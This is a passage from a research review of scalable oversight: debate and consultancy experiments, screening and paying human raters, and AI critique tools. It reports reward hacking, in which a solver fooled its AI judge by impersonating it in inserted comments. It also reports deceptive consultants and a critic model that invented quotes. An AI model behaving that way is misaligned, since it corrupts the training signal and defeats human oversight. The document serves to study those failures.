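Consultancy judges also scored badly under the team's scoring rule. In three of the four set-ups, the average judge would have scored higher by reporting 50 percent confidence at the start and stopping there. Judges got most answers right, but they were sometimes very confident in a wrong one, and they lost points for each extra round.

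Human consultants arguing for a wrong answer deceived judges 40 percent of the time, while GPT-4 deceived them only 13 percent of the time. That is probably why debate had no advantage with GPT-4. When a consultant lies unconvincingly, the judge can detect the lie without an opponent to expose it. GPT-4 is also far weaker than current models, so this result is weak evidence of how persuasive a current model would be as a consultant.

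Michael and colleagues then examined every human debate and consultancy that the judge got wrong, about 25 of each. A single error could have several causes.

| Cause | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side did not present important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side played on a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
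| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

This is one of the few direct counts of comprehension failures. Judges misread the question in about four of the 154 debates, much like the layperson in Irving and Askell's anecdote. They may also have overlooked some arguments because they didn't understand them, but a judge can miss a clear argument by skimming. In consultancies, the most common problem was access, because the judge never saw the evidence that would have settled the question.

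In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found a clear advantage for debate with AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, wrote 16 drafts for each turn, and a model picked the most persuasive one. Debates lasted three rounds, and transcripts could not exceed 900 words. The judges again could not see the story, but a program marked whether each quote appeared in it. Twenty-one human judges remained after training and screening.

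| What the judge had | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two options only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Debate's advantage over consultancy was significant whether human judges read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) or asked questions during the session (p = 0.048). Asking questions did not make debate judges more accurate, which surprised the researchers, since judges could use their questions to steer debaters towards points the judges were unsure about.

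Human judges' confidence also helped predict their accuracy. After reading a finished debate, judges were at least 75 percent confident in their verdicts on 65 percent of the questions, and they got 94 percent of those right. A developer could train on the confident verdicts and send the remaining questions to someone who reads the full text.

Khan and colleagues also found that AI judges reached more accurate verdicts when the debaters were more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped the debater with the correct answer more than their opponent. When a consultant was more persuasive, however, verdicts became less accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) links this drop in accuracy to judges agreeing with the consultant more often, and notes that consultancy can encourage automation bias, which is too much trust in an automated adviser. The consultancy results are a reason to worry about ordinary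 RLHF, where a rater usually hears no opposing case.

### Why the results conflict

The four experiments used questions from the same dataset, but they differed in several ways at once.

| Experiment | Access to the passage | Exchange | Comparison | Correct with debate, and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | All of it, for 90 seconds | One argument each | Snippets alone | 68–72%, 72–74% |
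| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | All of it, for 5 minutes | Argument and rebuttal | Snippets alone | 72%, 75% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Quotes only | 2.7 rounds on average | Consultancy | 84%, 74% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Quotes only | 3 rounds | Consultancy | 88%, 78% |

The choice of comparison probably explains much of the conflict. In both Parrish experiments, the judges without arguments already had quotes chosen by both sides and could look up anything else. Debate can much more easily improve on consultancy, where the judge has quotes chosen by one adviser, who may be hiding the evidence that matters. Human consultants quoted slightly more text per round than human debaters did, so their judges lacked quotes chosen by an opponent.

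Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage, so some of the advantage must come from finding evidence rather than judging it better. They also note that a consultant forced to defend an answer it would not have chosen may be an artificially weak comparison.

Judges who never saw the passage scored 84 to 88 percent, while judges who could search it scored 68 to 75 percent, and the comparison doesn't explain this gap. The gap exists partly because Michael's and Khan's teams kept only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly, which removed many ambiguous ones. They also gave their judges no strict time limit, trained or recruited them more carefully, and let debaters choose new quotes during the debate. Any of these differences could have raised accuracy,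 and nobody has varied them one at a time with human judges.

Neither Michael's team nor Khan's showed human judges both sides' quotes without the arguments, and this is the most useful missing comparison. If judges who saw only the quotes had also scored close to 88 percent, the arguments would have contributed little beyond selecting the quotes. The snippet results make this plausible.

For stories like these, quotes and arguments can replace most of the reading if judges can trust the quotes. Khan and colleagues stress this condition because, without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to tell. But the debaters mainly made up for the judges' lack of access to the text. The stories need no specialist knowledge, so judges could usually understand a decisive quote once they saw it.

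Debates about a technical report are harder to judge. In the drug-trial example, an honest debater could quote the confidence interval of 0.78 to 1.06, and the software could confirm that the report contains it. The opponent could reply that the report's best estimate is a 9 percent reduction, which is also true. A judge who doesn't know what the interval means would have to learn it from the two debaters, who each want to win.

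The honest debater may not always have a short explanation. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes earlier findings on obfuscated arguments, in which a debater defends a wrong answer with a long, complicated chain of reasoning. The opponent may have no simple rebuttal, and the judge must then follow the whole chain or guess.

### Claims outside the judge's expertise

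Two more recent experiments tested debate on factual claims, where judges lacked knowledge or held mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Even someone who rightly believes that masks work can misjudge a narrower claim, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

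Judges gave an answer, took part in a three-round debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and answered again. The AI debaters and consultants had relevant sources to cite. The team collected 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

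Debate mainly protected judges from being talked out of correct answers. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 percent of debates and 22.9 percent of consultancies. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge abandoned it about half the time. Among sceptical judges, the final difference between debate and consultancy was not significant.

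Even after a debate, judges were wrong in about 134 of the 448 sessions and were often too confident. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. A judge who always reported 50 percent confidence would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, only slightly better, and 0.335 after consultancies.

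For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life. They balanced the groups so that about half of the judges began with a false general belief about their topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to accept that US policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market.

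The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words. Unlike the debaters in the QuALITY experiments, they had no hidden text to quote from. The 507 participants were split across five conditions, and each participant judged one topic.

In the basic debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = .028, corrected for multiple tests). With consultancy it went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which is no real change. So debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but more than four in ten people still chose the wrong answer.

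The gain may also be smaller than it looks. The percentages match 38 correct answers from 92 people at first and 53 at the end. If 92 people answered by tossing a coin, their score would be at least as far from 50 percent as the final one about one time in six. The debate group also happened to start about ten points below the consultancy group, and people who guessed again would have tended to move back towards 50 percent.

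In another condition, judges read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4 percent of the time, compared with 50.6 percent on the question they answered before the debate. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that corrections carry over to related questions, but the 58.4 percent was not significantly better than guessing.

Combining judges helped somewhat. When the team grouped people's answers and weighted each vote by the person's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Having judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after. Even the best of these methods left about a third of groups with the wrong answer, as we would expect if some arguments mislead most readers.

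Debate had mixed effects on AI judges on the same topics. When the judges were given no planted beliefs, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after it read a debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though this could be chance, and a small Google model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The stronger models already knew most of the answers, so debate had less room to raise their accuracy and more room to lower it.

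Neither experiment can separate poor comprehension from other causes of judges' errors, because the researchers did not ask judges to restate the arguments. A judge who stays wrong may have misunderstood an argument, disbelieved a true one, or refused to give up an earlier view.

### Debate as a training signal

Recent work on training models through debate uses AI judges, so it tests whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one but does not test human comprehension.

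Elasky and colleagues measured how well debate labels answers but did not train a model on the labels. A stronger model answered programming or logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with each answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The judge had full access to the problem and answer. In the comparison condition, the stronger model defended its own answer without a critic.

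Debate improved the labels in three of five pairings of models, raising an F1 score averaged over correct and incorrect answers by 14 to 16 points and lowering the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 points. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the other two pairings, which showed no benefit, judges checked much less after seeing the critic's claims. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings.

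Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit. Debates could therefore be shorter, but this result may not hold during training, when both sides learn to persuade the judge.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model on competition-style maths problems. One copy of a Gemini model wrote a solution and another copy criticised it. A weaker Gemini model, which did not change during training, voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. For example, if six votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. For comparison, the team trained a solver with the same judge but no critic.

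Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge by impersonating it in inserted comments. By 30 percent of the way through training, it did this in about 90 percent of its answers. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters because a developer without gold labels can't tell when to stop training.

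Peak accuracy was 72.6 percent without a critic, 74.7 percent with one, and 77.3 percent when the team used gold labels to reward correct answers directly. Debate therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap between the AI judge alone and gold labels.

The critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution, so it became adversarial even when instructed to confirm correct work. When the team weakened the judge by restricting its reasoning, the critic often invented quotes from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Allowing the solver a rebuttal helped the weakened judge. A tool that checks quotes, like the one in Khan's experiment, might have caught the invented ones.

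In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. But Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that such limits can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. A human judge who doesn't know what a confidence interval is may need more than 150 words to see why a summary is wrong.

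## Testing raters, training them and giving them time

Debate helps a judge who hasn't read the text. A developer can also hire people who read better, teach the raters it already has, or pay them to read for longer. Many projects do all three, but few have a comparison group that would show whether any of these measures helped.

### Reading tests for raters

For their single-turn debate experiment, Parrish and colleagues considered only crowdworkers with at least 5,000 completed tasks and a 98 percent approval rating. They gave 140 of them a 3,500-word text with 15 four-option questions, and 77 passed the 85 percent threshold. After a second test on timed judging, 57 qualified as pilot judges. Candidates for the main experiment took an easier test, with ten questions on five passages of at most 184 words, but 151 of 400 experienced crowdworkers still failed it.

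Pass rates can be low even when the texts are short. In *TORQUE*, Ning, Wu and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers write and answer questions about the order of events in two-sentence news passages. About one in three passed the first test within three attempts. The team then checked small batches of real work by hand and approved roughly one in three.

Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, screened 200 crowdworkers to find people to evaluate summaries. They gave the workers instructions and worked examples, then had them judge three summaries on six qualities, such as accuracy and grammar. Sixty-two failed an attention check and another 112 made more than one mistake. The other 26 could go on to rate 40 more summaries, and 12 finished.

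Two dataset papers describe how they screened their raters. For *SafeTutors* (2026), which tests the safety of AI tutors, crowdworkers had to classify the risks in exchanges between students and tutors. *Automated Generation of Accurate Privacy Captions From Android Source Code* (2026) started with verified professionals who knew Java. The researchers checked by hand whether each person had picked out the relevant lines of code, which is close to a direct test of comprehension, and invited back only about half.

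| Screening | What candidates read | Took the first test | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, pilot judges | A 3,500-word text, then timed judging | 140 | 57 (41%) |
| Parrish and colleagues, main judges | Five short passages | 400 | 249 (62%) |
| Ning and colleagues | Two-sentence passages | Not reported | 63 (about 1 in 9) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Documents and summaries | 200 | 12 (6%) |
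| *SafeTutors* | Ten tutoring exchanges | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| *Automated Generation of Accurate Privacy Captions From Android Source Code* | Ten samples of source code | 30 | 16 (53%) |

Chatbot developers have often tested raters for things other than reading, such as agreement with the developers' own judgments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI, when choosing raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, looked for people who agreed with its researchers at least 75 percent of the time, both on which content was sensitive and on which answers were better. OpenAI also graded how well candidates answered sensitive prompts themselves. *Llama 2* (2023), on a model from Meta, describes a timed first test that included reading comprehension, grammar and writing style. To pass a later test, candidates had to agree with the team on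 more than 26 of 31 questions about the quality of answers.

Some projects instead remove raters once the work has begun. For the Community Alignment dataset, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that the team dropped more than 350 people who failed several quality checks. In one check, the prompt asked for a school science essay, but only one of the responses was an essay, and another was about booking a cruise. Like the misplaced answers Hosking's team used, this check catches people who aren't paying attention but not people who misread.

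### Selection is not learning

Removing the weaker readers from a group raises its average score, even if nobody's reading improves. Suppose half the candidates for a 15-question test answer 90 percent of such questions correctly in the long run, and the other half 75 percent. If passing requires 13 correct answers, 82 percent of the stronger readers pass, and so do 24 percent of the weaker ones, by luck. Average ability rises from 82.5 percent among all candidates to about 87 percent among those who pass.

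Raters who pass will have averaged about 92 percent on the test, but good luck will have helped some of them pass, so a developer who quotes that score will overstate how well they read.

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment that shows how a strict standard can filter workers by accuracy. The experimenters randomly assigned 1,134 crowdworkers, who were checking descriptions of images, to a strict or a lenient standard for accepting their work. Accuracy averaged between 93 and 95 percent under every condition, so the strict standard didn't make people more careful. But when people could see their own score and needed 96 percent to be sure of acceptance, 200 out of 267 stopped working once they fell below that level.

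Selecting raters can still help. In a later task, Zhang and colleagues asked raters how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.53 among eight of the crowdworkers they had selected and 0.08 among people who had not gone through the tests. The selected group had also seen the training examples and shown they were willing to finish a long job, so the reading test may not explain the whole difference.

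More agreement doesn't mean more accuracy, either. The team found a correlation of 0.03 between the selected crowdworkers' scores and experts' scores, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65. That interval is so wide that the crowdworkers' scores could have matched the experts' fairly well or tended to run opposite to them.

Better evidence comes from a controlled experiment. *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data* (Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert, 2015) used 68,000 judgments to compare 34 ways of improving crowdwork. Screening people for relevant aptitudes and training them improved quality significantly over the control group, whether the researchers measured quality against experts' answers or the most common answer. However, the tasks required very little reading, because they involved tweets, lists of words and photographs.

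### What screening costs

Screening raters costs little. Zhang and colleagues spent $514 to find their 12 people, or about $43 each. Parrish and colleagues paid candidates for the pilot $5 to take the long reading test, $3 for passing it and another $3 for passing the second test. That comes to about $19 for each of the 57 judges, excluding platform fees and pay for the trial judgments. An hour of a well-paid specialist's time can cost several times as much.

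Candidates bear some of the cost too. Zhang's qualification task paid $1, or $2 an hour, and most people who took it got no further work from the project.

A more serious drawback of testing may be that it narrows the group of raters. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, of whom 90 percent had an undergraduate or master's degree and 75 percent were under 35. Just over half were from Southeast Asia and 17 percent from the United States. The hiring platforms may already have supplied mostly young graduates, so we can't tell whether the tests narrowed the group without knowing who failed them.

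Screening candidates for agreement with researchers removes people who misread, but it can also remove people who read correctly and have different values, and keep people who make the same mistakes as the researchers. A comprehension test with clear gold labels avoids much of this problem, but it can still favour people with more schooling, whose needs may differ from those of a chatbot's other users.

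### Practice, feedback and clearer rules

Raters don't seem to become much more accurate just by doing more work. Hata and colleagues followed crowdworkers who completed at least 100 tasks, some of them over several months. Accuracy went from 97.9 to 96.6 percent for describing images, from 88.4 to 87.5 percent for writing questions and answers about them, and from 88.1 to 89.0 percent for checking those questions and answers. The workers did become about 25 percent faster at checking.

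Because of this stability, a short paid trial may help a developer identify good raters about as well as a long one would, at least for image tasks. A person's average accuracy on their first five tasks predicted their accuracy at the end of the project to within 3.4 percentage points on average, while predicting the group average for everyone was off by 6.9 points.

Judges in the debate experiment who answered at least 50 questions in the same condition improved by about 4 percentage points between their first ten questions and their last ten. Parrish and colleagues told judges after each question whether they had been right. Hata's crowdworkers mostly didn't get this feedback. But every judge received it, so we can't separate its effect from that of familiarity with the task. Judges may also have become better at searching a passage without becoming better at understanding it.

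Individual coaching doesn't work for everyone. For *POQue* (2022), a dataset about events in stories, researchers reviewed each crowdworker's first 10 to 30 answers and sent comments. They excluded 16 people who seemed to be trying but still didn't follow the instructions after repeated feedback.

The evidence for clearer instructions is stronger. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, randomly gave 307 people either precise rules for labelling images, an incomplete set of rules, or a vague standard that left them to use their judgment. People with precise rules were 14 percent more accurate than people with the vague standard, and reported trouble with fewer images.

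A precise rule, like a scoring guide, can supply knowledge that a reader lacks, but only on the points its writer foresaw. None of these experiments trained people to read long technical documents and then compared them with an untrained group.

### Why an extra minute may not help

QuALITY's readers answered 48 percent of questions correctly in 45 seconds and about 91 percent with no time limit. Extra time seemed to make little difference in the pilots for the debate experiment, which used the same kind of passage. Parrish and colleagues tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and accuracy hardly changed. In the main experiment, where everyone had 90 seconds, people who took longer on average were not significantly more accurate.

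Reading speed can explain both findings. An average reader covers only about 6 percent of a 4,000-word passage in 60 seconds and 12 percent in 120. QuALITY's untimed readers could read everything, but under any of these limits the judge has to search for the answer. A second minute of searching may add little once the obvious keywords have failed.

Most judges in the main experiment also finished well before the 90-second limit, so a longer one would not have affected them. In the pilots, longer limits helped most when judges had only the passage and had to find the evidence themselves.

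Raters who choose to work slowly differ from those who work fast, so the lack of correlation between time spent and accuracy doesn't show that extra time is useless. Suppose a strong reader gets 80 percent right in 50 seconds and a weak reader gets 70 percent right in 80 seconds. Both might gain ten points from another 15 minutes, but comparing them would make extra time look harmful.

Other studies have also found only weak links between the time raters take and the quality of their work. In *Much Ado About Time* (Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2016), people labeled activities in short videos. A person's average time had a correlation of 0.227 with the share of activities they found and 0.036 with the share of their labels that were correct. Differences in time therefore accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in the first measure and almost none in the second. Zhang and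 colleagues kept only the unscreened crowdworkers who had taken at least the expected reading time and completed three or more tasks. Agreement among the 25 who remained was almost the same as before.

Raters need enough time to read the whole text and a reason to use that time, so a developer probably can't fix hasty ratings by discarding the fast raters or by adding one minute to a limit that is ten minutes too short.

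### What careful reading would cost

If a developer wanted 65,000 comparisons, as many as Stiennon's team released, and each involved a different 4,000-word report, raters would spend about 18,000 hours just reading the reports. That would cost about $290,000 at the $16 an hour QuALITY's readers earned, or about $5.5 million at the $300 an hour that some specialist work now pays.

One commenter on an online forum guessed that a model already trained on ratings of short texts might need only about 1,000 ratings of very long ones. A developer with a budget of $2 million could then spend $2,000 on each rating, enough for about ten hours of an experienced software engineer's time.

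In ten hours, the engineer could read a 4,000-word report several times, look up the statistics and check each claim in both summaries. But the commenter had in mind texts of a million tokens or more, which is roughly 750,000 words. Reading that much once takes about 53 hours, or $10,500 at the same $200 an hour. The $2,000 would pay for reading about a fifth of the text, so the rater would have to search it instead of reading it all, much like a judge given two minutes with a short story.

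| Text | Time to read once | Cost at $16 an hour | Cost at $200 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 words | 17 minutes | $4.50 | $56 |
| 40,000 words | 2.8 hours | $45 | $560 |
| 750,000 words | 53 hours | $840 | $10,500 |

The weak point in this calculation is the figure of 1,000 ratings. The commenter knew of no good experiments on how many long examples a model needs. If the true number were 20,000, even the limited reading would cost $40 million. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, ddkang assumes about $100 per human-labeled example, which would buy half an hour of the engineer's time, enough to read the 4,000-word report once and think about it for 13 minutes.

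Some developers have given raters more time. OpenAI's contractors for *WebGPT* (2021) took about ten minutes per comparison on average and earned an hourly wage, so they had no financial reason to rush. They agreed with the researchers 74 percent of the time, slightly less than the 77 percent in Stiennon's project. But the material was harder, and nobody tested the same comparisons at a faster pace, so we can't tell what effect the extra time had.

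A developer can lower the cost by getting more ratings from each reading. Sigurdsson and colleagues found that the time in seconds to answer Q questions about one of their videos was roughly

T = 14.1 + 1.15Q

Watching a video once at double speed and then answering 52 questions about it takes about 74 seconds, but watching it again for each question takes more than 13 minutes. People overlook more when they face 52 questions at once. Even so, when several workers each answered the long list, they found 76.7 percent of the known activities in 3.8 minutes of work, while workers asked one question at a time found 66.7 percent in 7.1 minutes.

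Reading a report also takes a fixed amount of time, however many comparisons follow. If a report takes 17 minutes to read and each pair of summaries takes 3 more to compare, one comparison takes 20 minutes, while ten on the same report take 47 minutes, or under 5 each. But a rater who misunderstands the report may get all ten wrong. Giving the report to two or three people would reveal some of those mistakes and still take much less time than ten separate readings.

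### Judging one claim at a time

Raters might also do better if they judged a long summary in pieces. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LongEval*, compared the two approaches on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles, each about 200 words long. In one version, three people gave each whole summary a score for faithfulness to its source. In the other, three people marked each short unit, usually a clause, as supported or unsupported, and the summary's score was the share of supported units:

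F = (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ)/n

Each F on the right is 1 if the source supports that unit and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows how much people's scores for the same summary typically differed, as a standard deviation on a 100-point scale.

| Source | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with less copied text in the summaries | 11.7 | 9.3 |

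This gain in consistency doesn't show that the ratings were more accurate. If one person rejects clauses 3 and 7 of a 20-clause summary and another rejects clauses 12 and 15, both give it 90 points while disagreeing about every error. For the stories, the whole-summary scores also came from an earlier project with different raters. Both methods ranked the summarisation systems in the same order.

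Krishna and colleagues measured accuracy in a separate test with planted errors. People who had the full story and no other aid judged 93 percent of clauses correctly, far better than most raters in earlier sections. No group judged the same summaries as a whole, so the test doesn't show how much judging clause by clause helped. At 93 percent accuracy per clause, a rater would judge all 20 clauses of a summary correctly only about 23 percent of the time if mistakes were independent.

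Raters who judge smaller units still need to read the source. Almost all of the raters who answered the team's questions said they had to read the entire document first. In the test with planted errors, the median time per clause was 116 seconds for the first five clauses and 41 seconds for all clauses, which is consistent with raters needing a lot of time at the start to get to know the story.

Raters can save some work by judging a random half of the clauses. Their scores ranked summaries much as the full scores did (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89), though people's scores differed by 30 to 40 percent more. This worked because the summarisation models of the time made many errors. If a current model's summary contains one false claim, a rater who checks half the clauses has an even chance of skipping it.

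### Paying for accuracy

Bonuses for accuracy can make people read more carefully. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) asked 1,000 crowdworkers to proofread articles of 500 to 700 words, each with 20 planted typos. Everyone earned 50 cents, and some could earn another dollar by finding at least 75 percent of the typos that other workers found. Those offered the bonus caught 1.3 more typos on average than those who weren't.

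An unconditional extra dollar had the same effect but cost more because everyone received it. In a follow-up, offering a bonus of only 5 cents had little or no effect. Each additional minute workers spent was associated with finding 0.42 more typos. Unlike the debate judges, these workers could read the whole text in a few minutes, so they used extra time to read it more closely.

Bonuses did not help with every task. When the team asked people to transcribe short recordings of speakers with heavy accents, accuracy was 75.4 percent without a bonus, and none of three bonus schemes improved it significantly. The workers apparently couldn't make out the remaining words however hard they tried. A bonus may likewise not help a rater who doesn't know what a confidence interval is, so bonuses are better for reducing haste than for fixing poor comprehension.

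The effect of bonuses varied in later studies. In the image-labelling trial, Laux and colleagues found that adding a £3 accuracy bonus to £4.50 in pay raised accuracy by only 3 percent, much less than clear rules did. Rules and a bonus together gave the best accuracy, about 87 percent, but people in that group took 32 percent longer than those with neither. *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives* (2016), which had 1,135 crowdworkers label emotions, found that the way researchers described a bonus affected label quality on difficult items but not easy ones. The debate judges earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a correct answer, but Parrish and colleagues did not try other pay schemes, so their results can't show whether the bonus helped.

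A developer who wants to pay for accuracy also needs a way to measure it. Ho and colleagues could use other workers' findings as the standard because people rarely disagree about whether a word is misspelt. If most raters of the drug-trial summaries miss the false claim in B, a bonus for matching the majority would go to them and not to the few who read the confidence interval correctly.

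## Tools that help raters read and check

Bonuses and extra time leave all of the checking to the rater, but developers can also give raters AI tools that point out errors, look up evidence or split a long task into short ones. A tool may help a rater understand the text, or the rater may just adopt the tool's answer. Accuracy can rise in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers have to look at what raters do when the tool is wrong.

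### Critiques written by a model

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained an OpenAI model to criticise summaries. Each summary answered a question about one aspect of a passage of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. Raters listed every flaw they could find, with no time limit. Half the time they also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

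Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted and tried to make hard to detect. The same writers later judged whether the raters' criticisms were valid. The last row of the table follows from the two rows above it.

| Summaries with a planted flaw | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Raters found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
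| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid criticisms per summary | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The share of criticisms that were false alarms hardly changed, but raters made more criticisms, so the number of false alarms rose by about 70 percent. Even with help, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws. Their instructions were to read only as much of the passage as they needed, so the critiques may have helped partly by pointing to sentences that raters would otherwise have skipped.

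RLHF raters usually compare two outputs instead of listing flaws, and Saunders and colleagues got weaker results when they tested critiques on comparisons. Model-written critiques made raters faster, but the gain in accuracy was small enough to be noise. Human-written critiques did improve accuracy significantly, so the model's may not have been good enough. The gold label was also the majority view of five unaided raters, so a rater who used a critique to catch a flaw that most of the five had missed would have scored worse.

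OpenAI later tried the idea on code with a stronger model. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. They then ranked several critiques of each altered program, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a critic called CriticGPT.

Contractors reviewed programs either with CriticGPT's comments or unaided, and other contractors compared the reviews. When the programs contained natural bugs that an earlier rater had caught, they preferred assisted reviews to unaided ones 60.4 percent of the time and CriticGPT's own reviews to unaided ones 62.8 percent of the time, so adding a person did not clearly improve the review overall. Assisted reviewers did report fewer imaginary or trivial bugs than CriticGPT alone, but more than unaided reviewers.

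These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. That was plenty of time, but their reviews were evidently still not thorough. The team thought the reviewers did worse than the models mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, second because they lacked knowledge, for example of a particular software library, and third because the bugs were difficult.

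McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, a second rater who saw the critique agreed in 24 percent of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw no critique lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers that much only 6 percent of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24 percent covers only answers the critic had flagged, but it shows that critiques can uncover mistakes in real ratings.

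In a harder test, contractors had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a competition problem, one correct and one incorrect, without running the code. Critiques of both solutions made no significant difference. The team had sampled many solutions to find correct ones, and the critic could not spot the bugs in the wrong ones.

Developers now also use people to check AI critiques. For *Counsel* (2026), a dataset about AI agents, people checked whether AI judges had correctly located and described agents' errors. To save labour, they reviewed only runs in which a judge had flagged at least one error. They could therefore reject false alarms but could not find errors in runs that no judge had flagged.

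### Conversations, and the test of simple deference

A rater can also question the model directly. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people 100 multiple-choice questions and an Anthropic chatbot that often made mistakes. One group answered exam questions from the MMLU test. The other answered questions about QuALITY passages, with only five minutes for each.

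People who could talk to the chatbot scored about 10 points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Each group had only five people, and the team left out the best performer in each because that person had outscored the chatbot without help. The results therefore describe people who perform worse overall than the chatbot when working alone.

These people could have made similar gains without questioning the chatbot skilfully. Suppose a person is sure of the answer to 30 percent of four-option questions and guesses the rest, and the model is right 60 percent of the time on both groups of questions. Alone, the person scores 47.5 percent. If they answer what they know and copy the model on everything else, without checking anything it wrote, they score 72 percent, which is 12 points higher than the model's own score.

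*Confirmation bias* reanalyses the data from Bowman and colleagues and finds signs of this strategy. On the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly, though this could also be because people talked longer about harder questions. The paper acknowledges that the strategy doesn't explain the gains on QuALITY, where a person and a model may contribute different skills. But on the exam questions, any advantage from people knowing things the model doesn't will shrink as models learn more.

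To find out whether a rater adds anything, we can split the rater's accuracy by whether the model was right:

accuracy = a·q₁ + (1 − a)·q₀

Here a is the share of questions the model gets right, q₁ is the rater's accuracy on those questions, and q₀ is the rater's accuracy on the questions the model gets wrong. A rater who always copies the model has a q₁ of 1 and a q₀ of 0, so their accuracy is a. A rater does better than that only if the mistakes they correct outnumber the right answers they reject.

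The first of two new experiments in *Confirmation bias* applied this test to 192 people. Each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They could talk to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and knew it was usually but not always right. The researchers chose each person's questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of the four.

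Participants' accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent after the conversation, but they would have scored 75 percent by copying the model's answers. The model was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and participants got 72 of those right. Their overall score implies that they also got about 100 questions wrong that the model had answered correctly.

In most of the 72 corrections, people had done some checking. In 40 cases they drew out a contradiction, combined parts of several replies into an answer, or both. In another 20, the model had argued for the right answer at some point in the conversation. A model that made the same mistake consistently would give raters fewer such clues.

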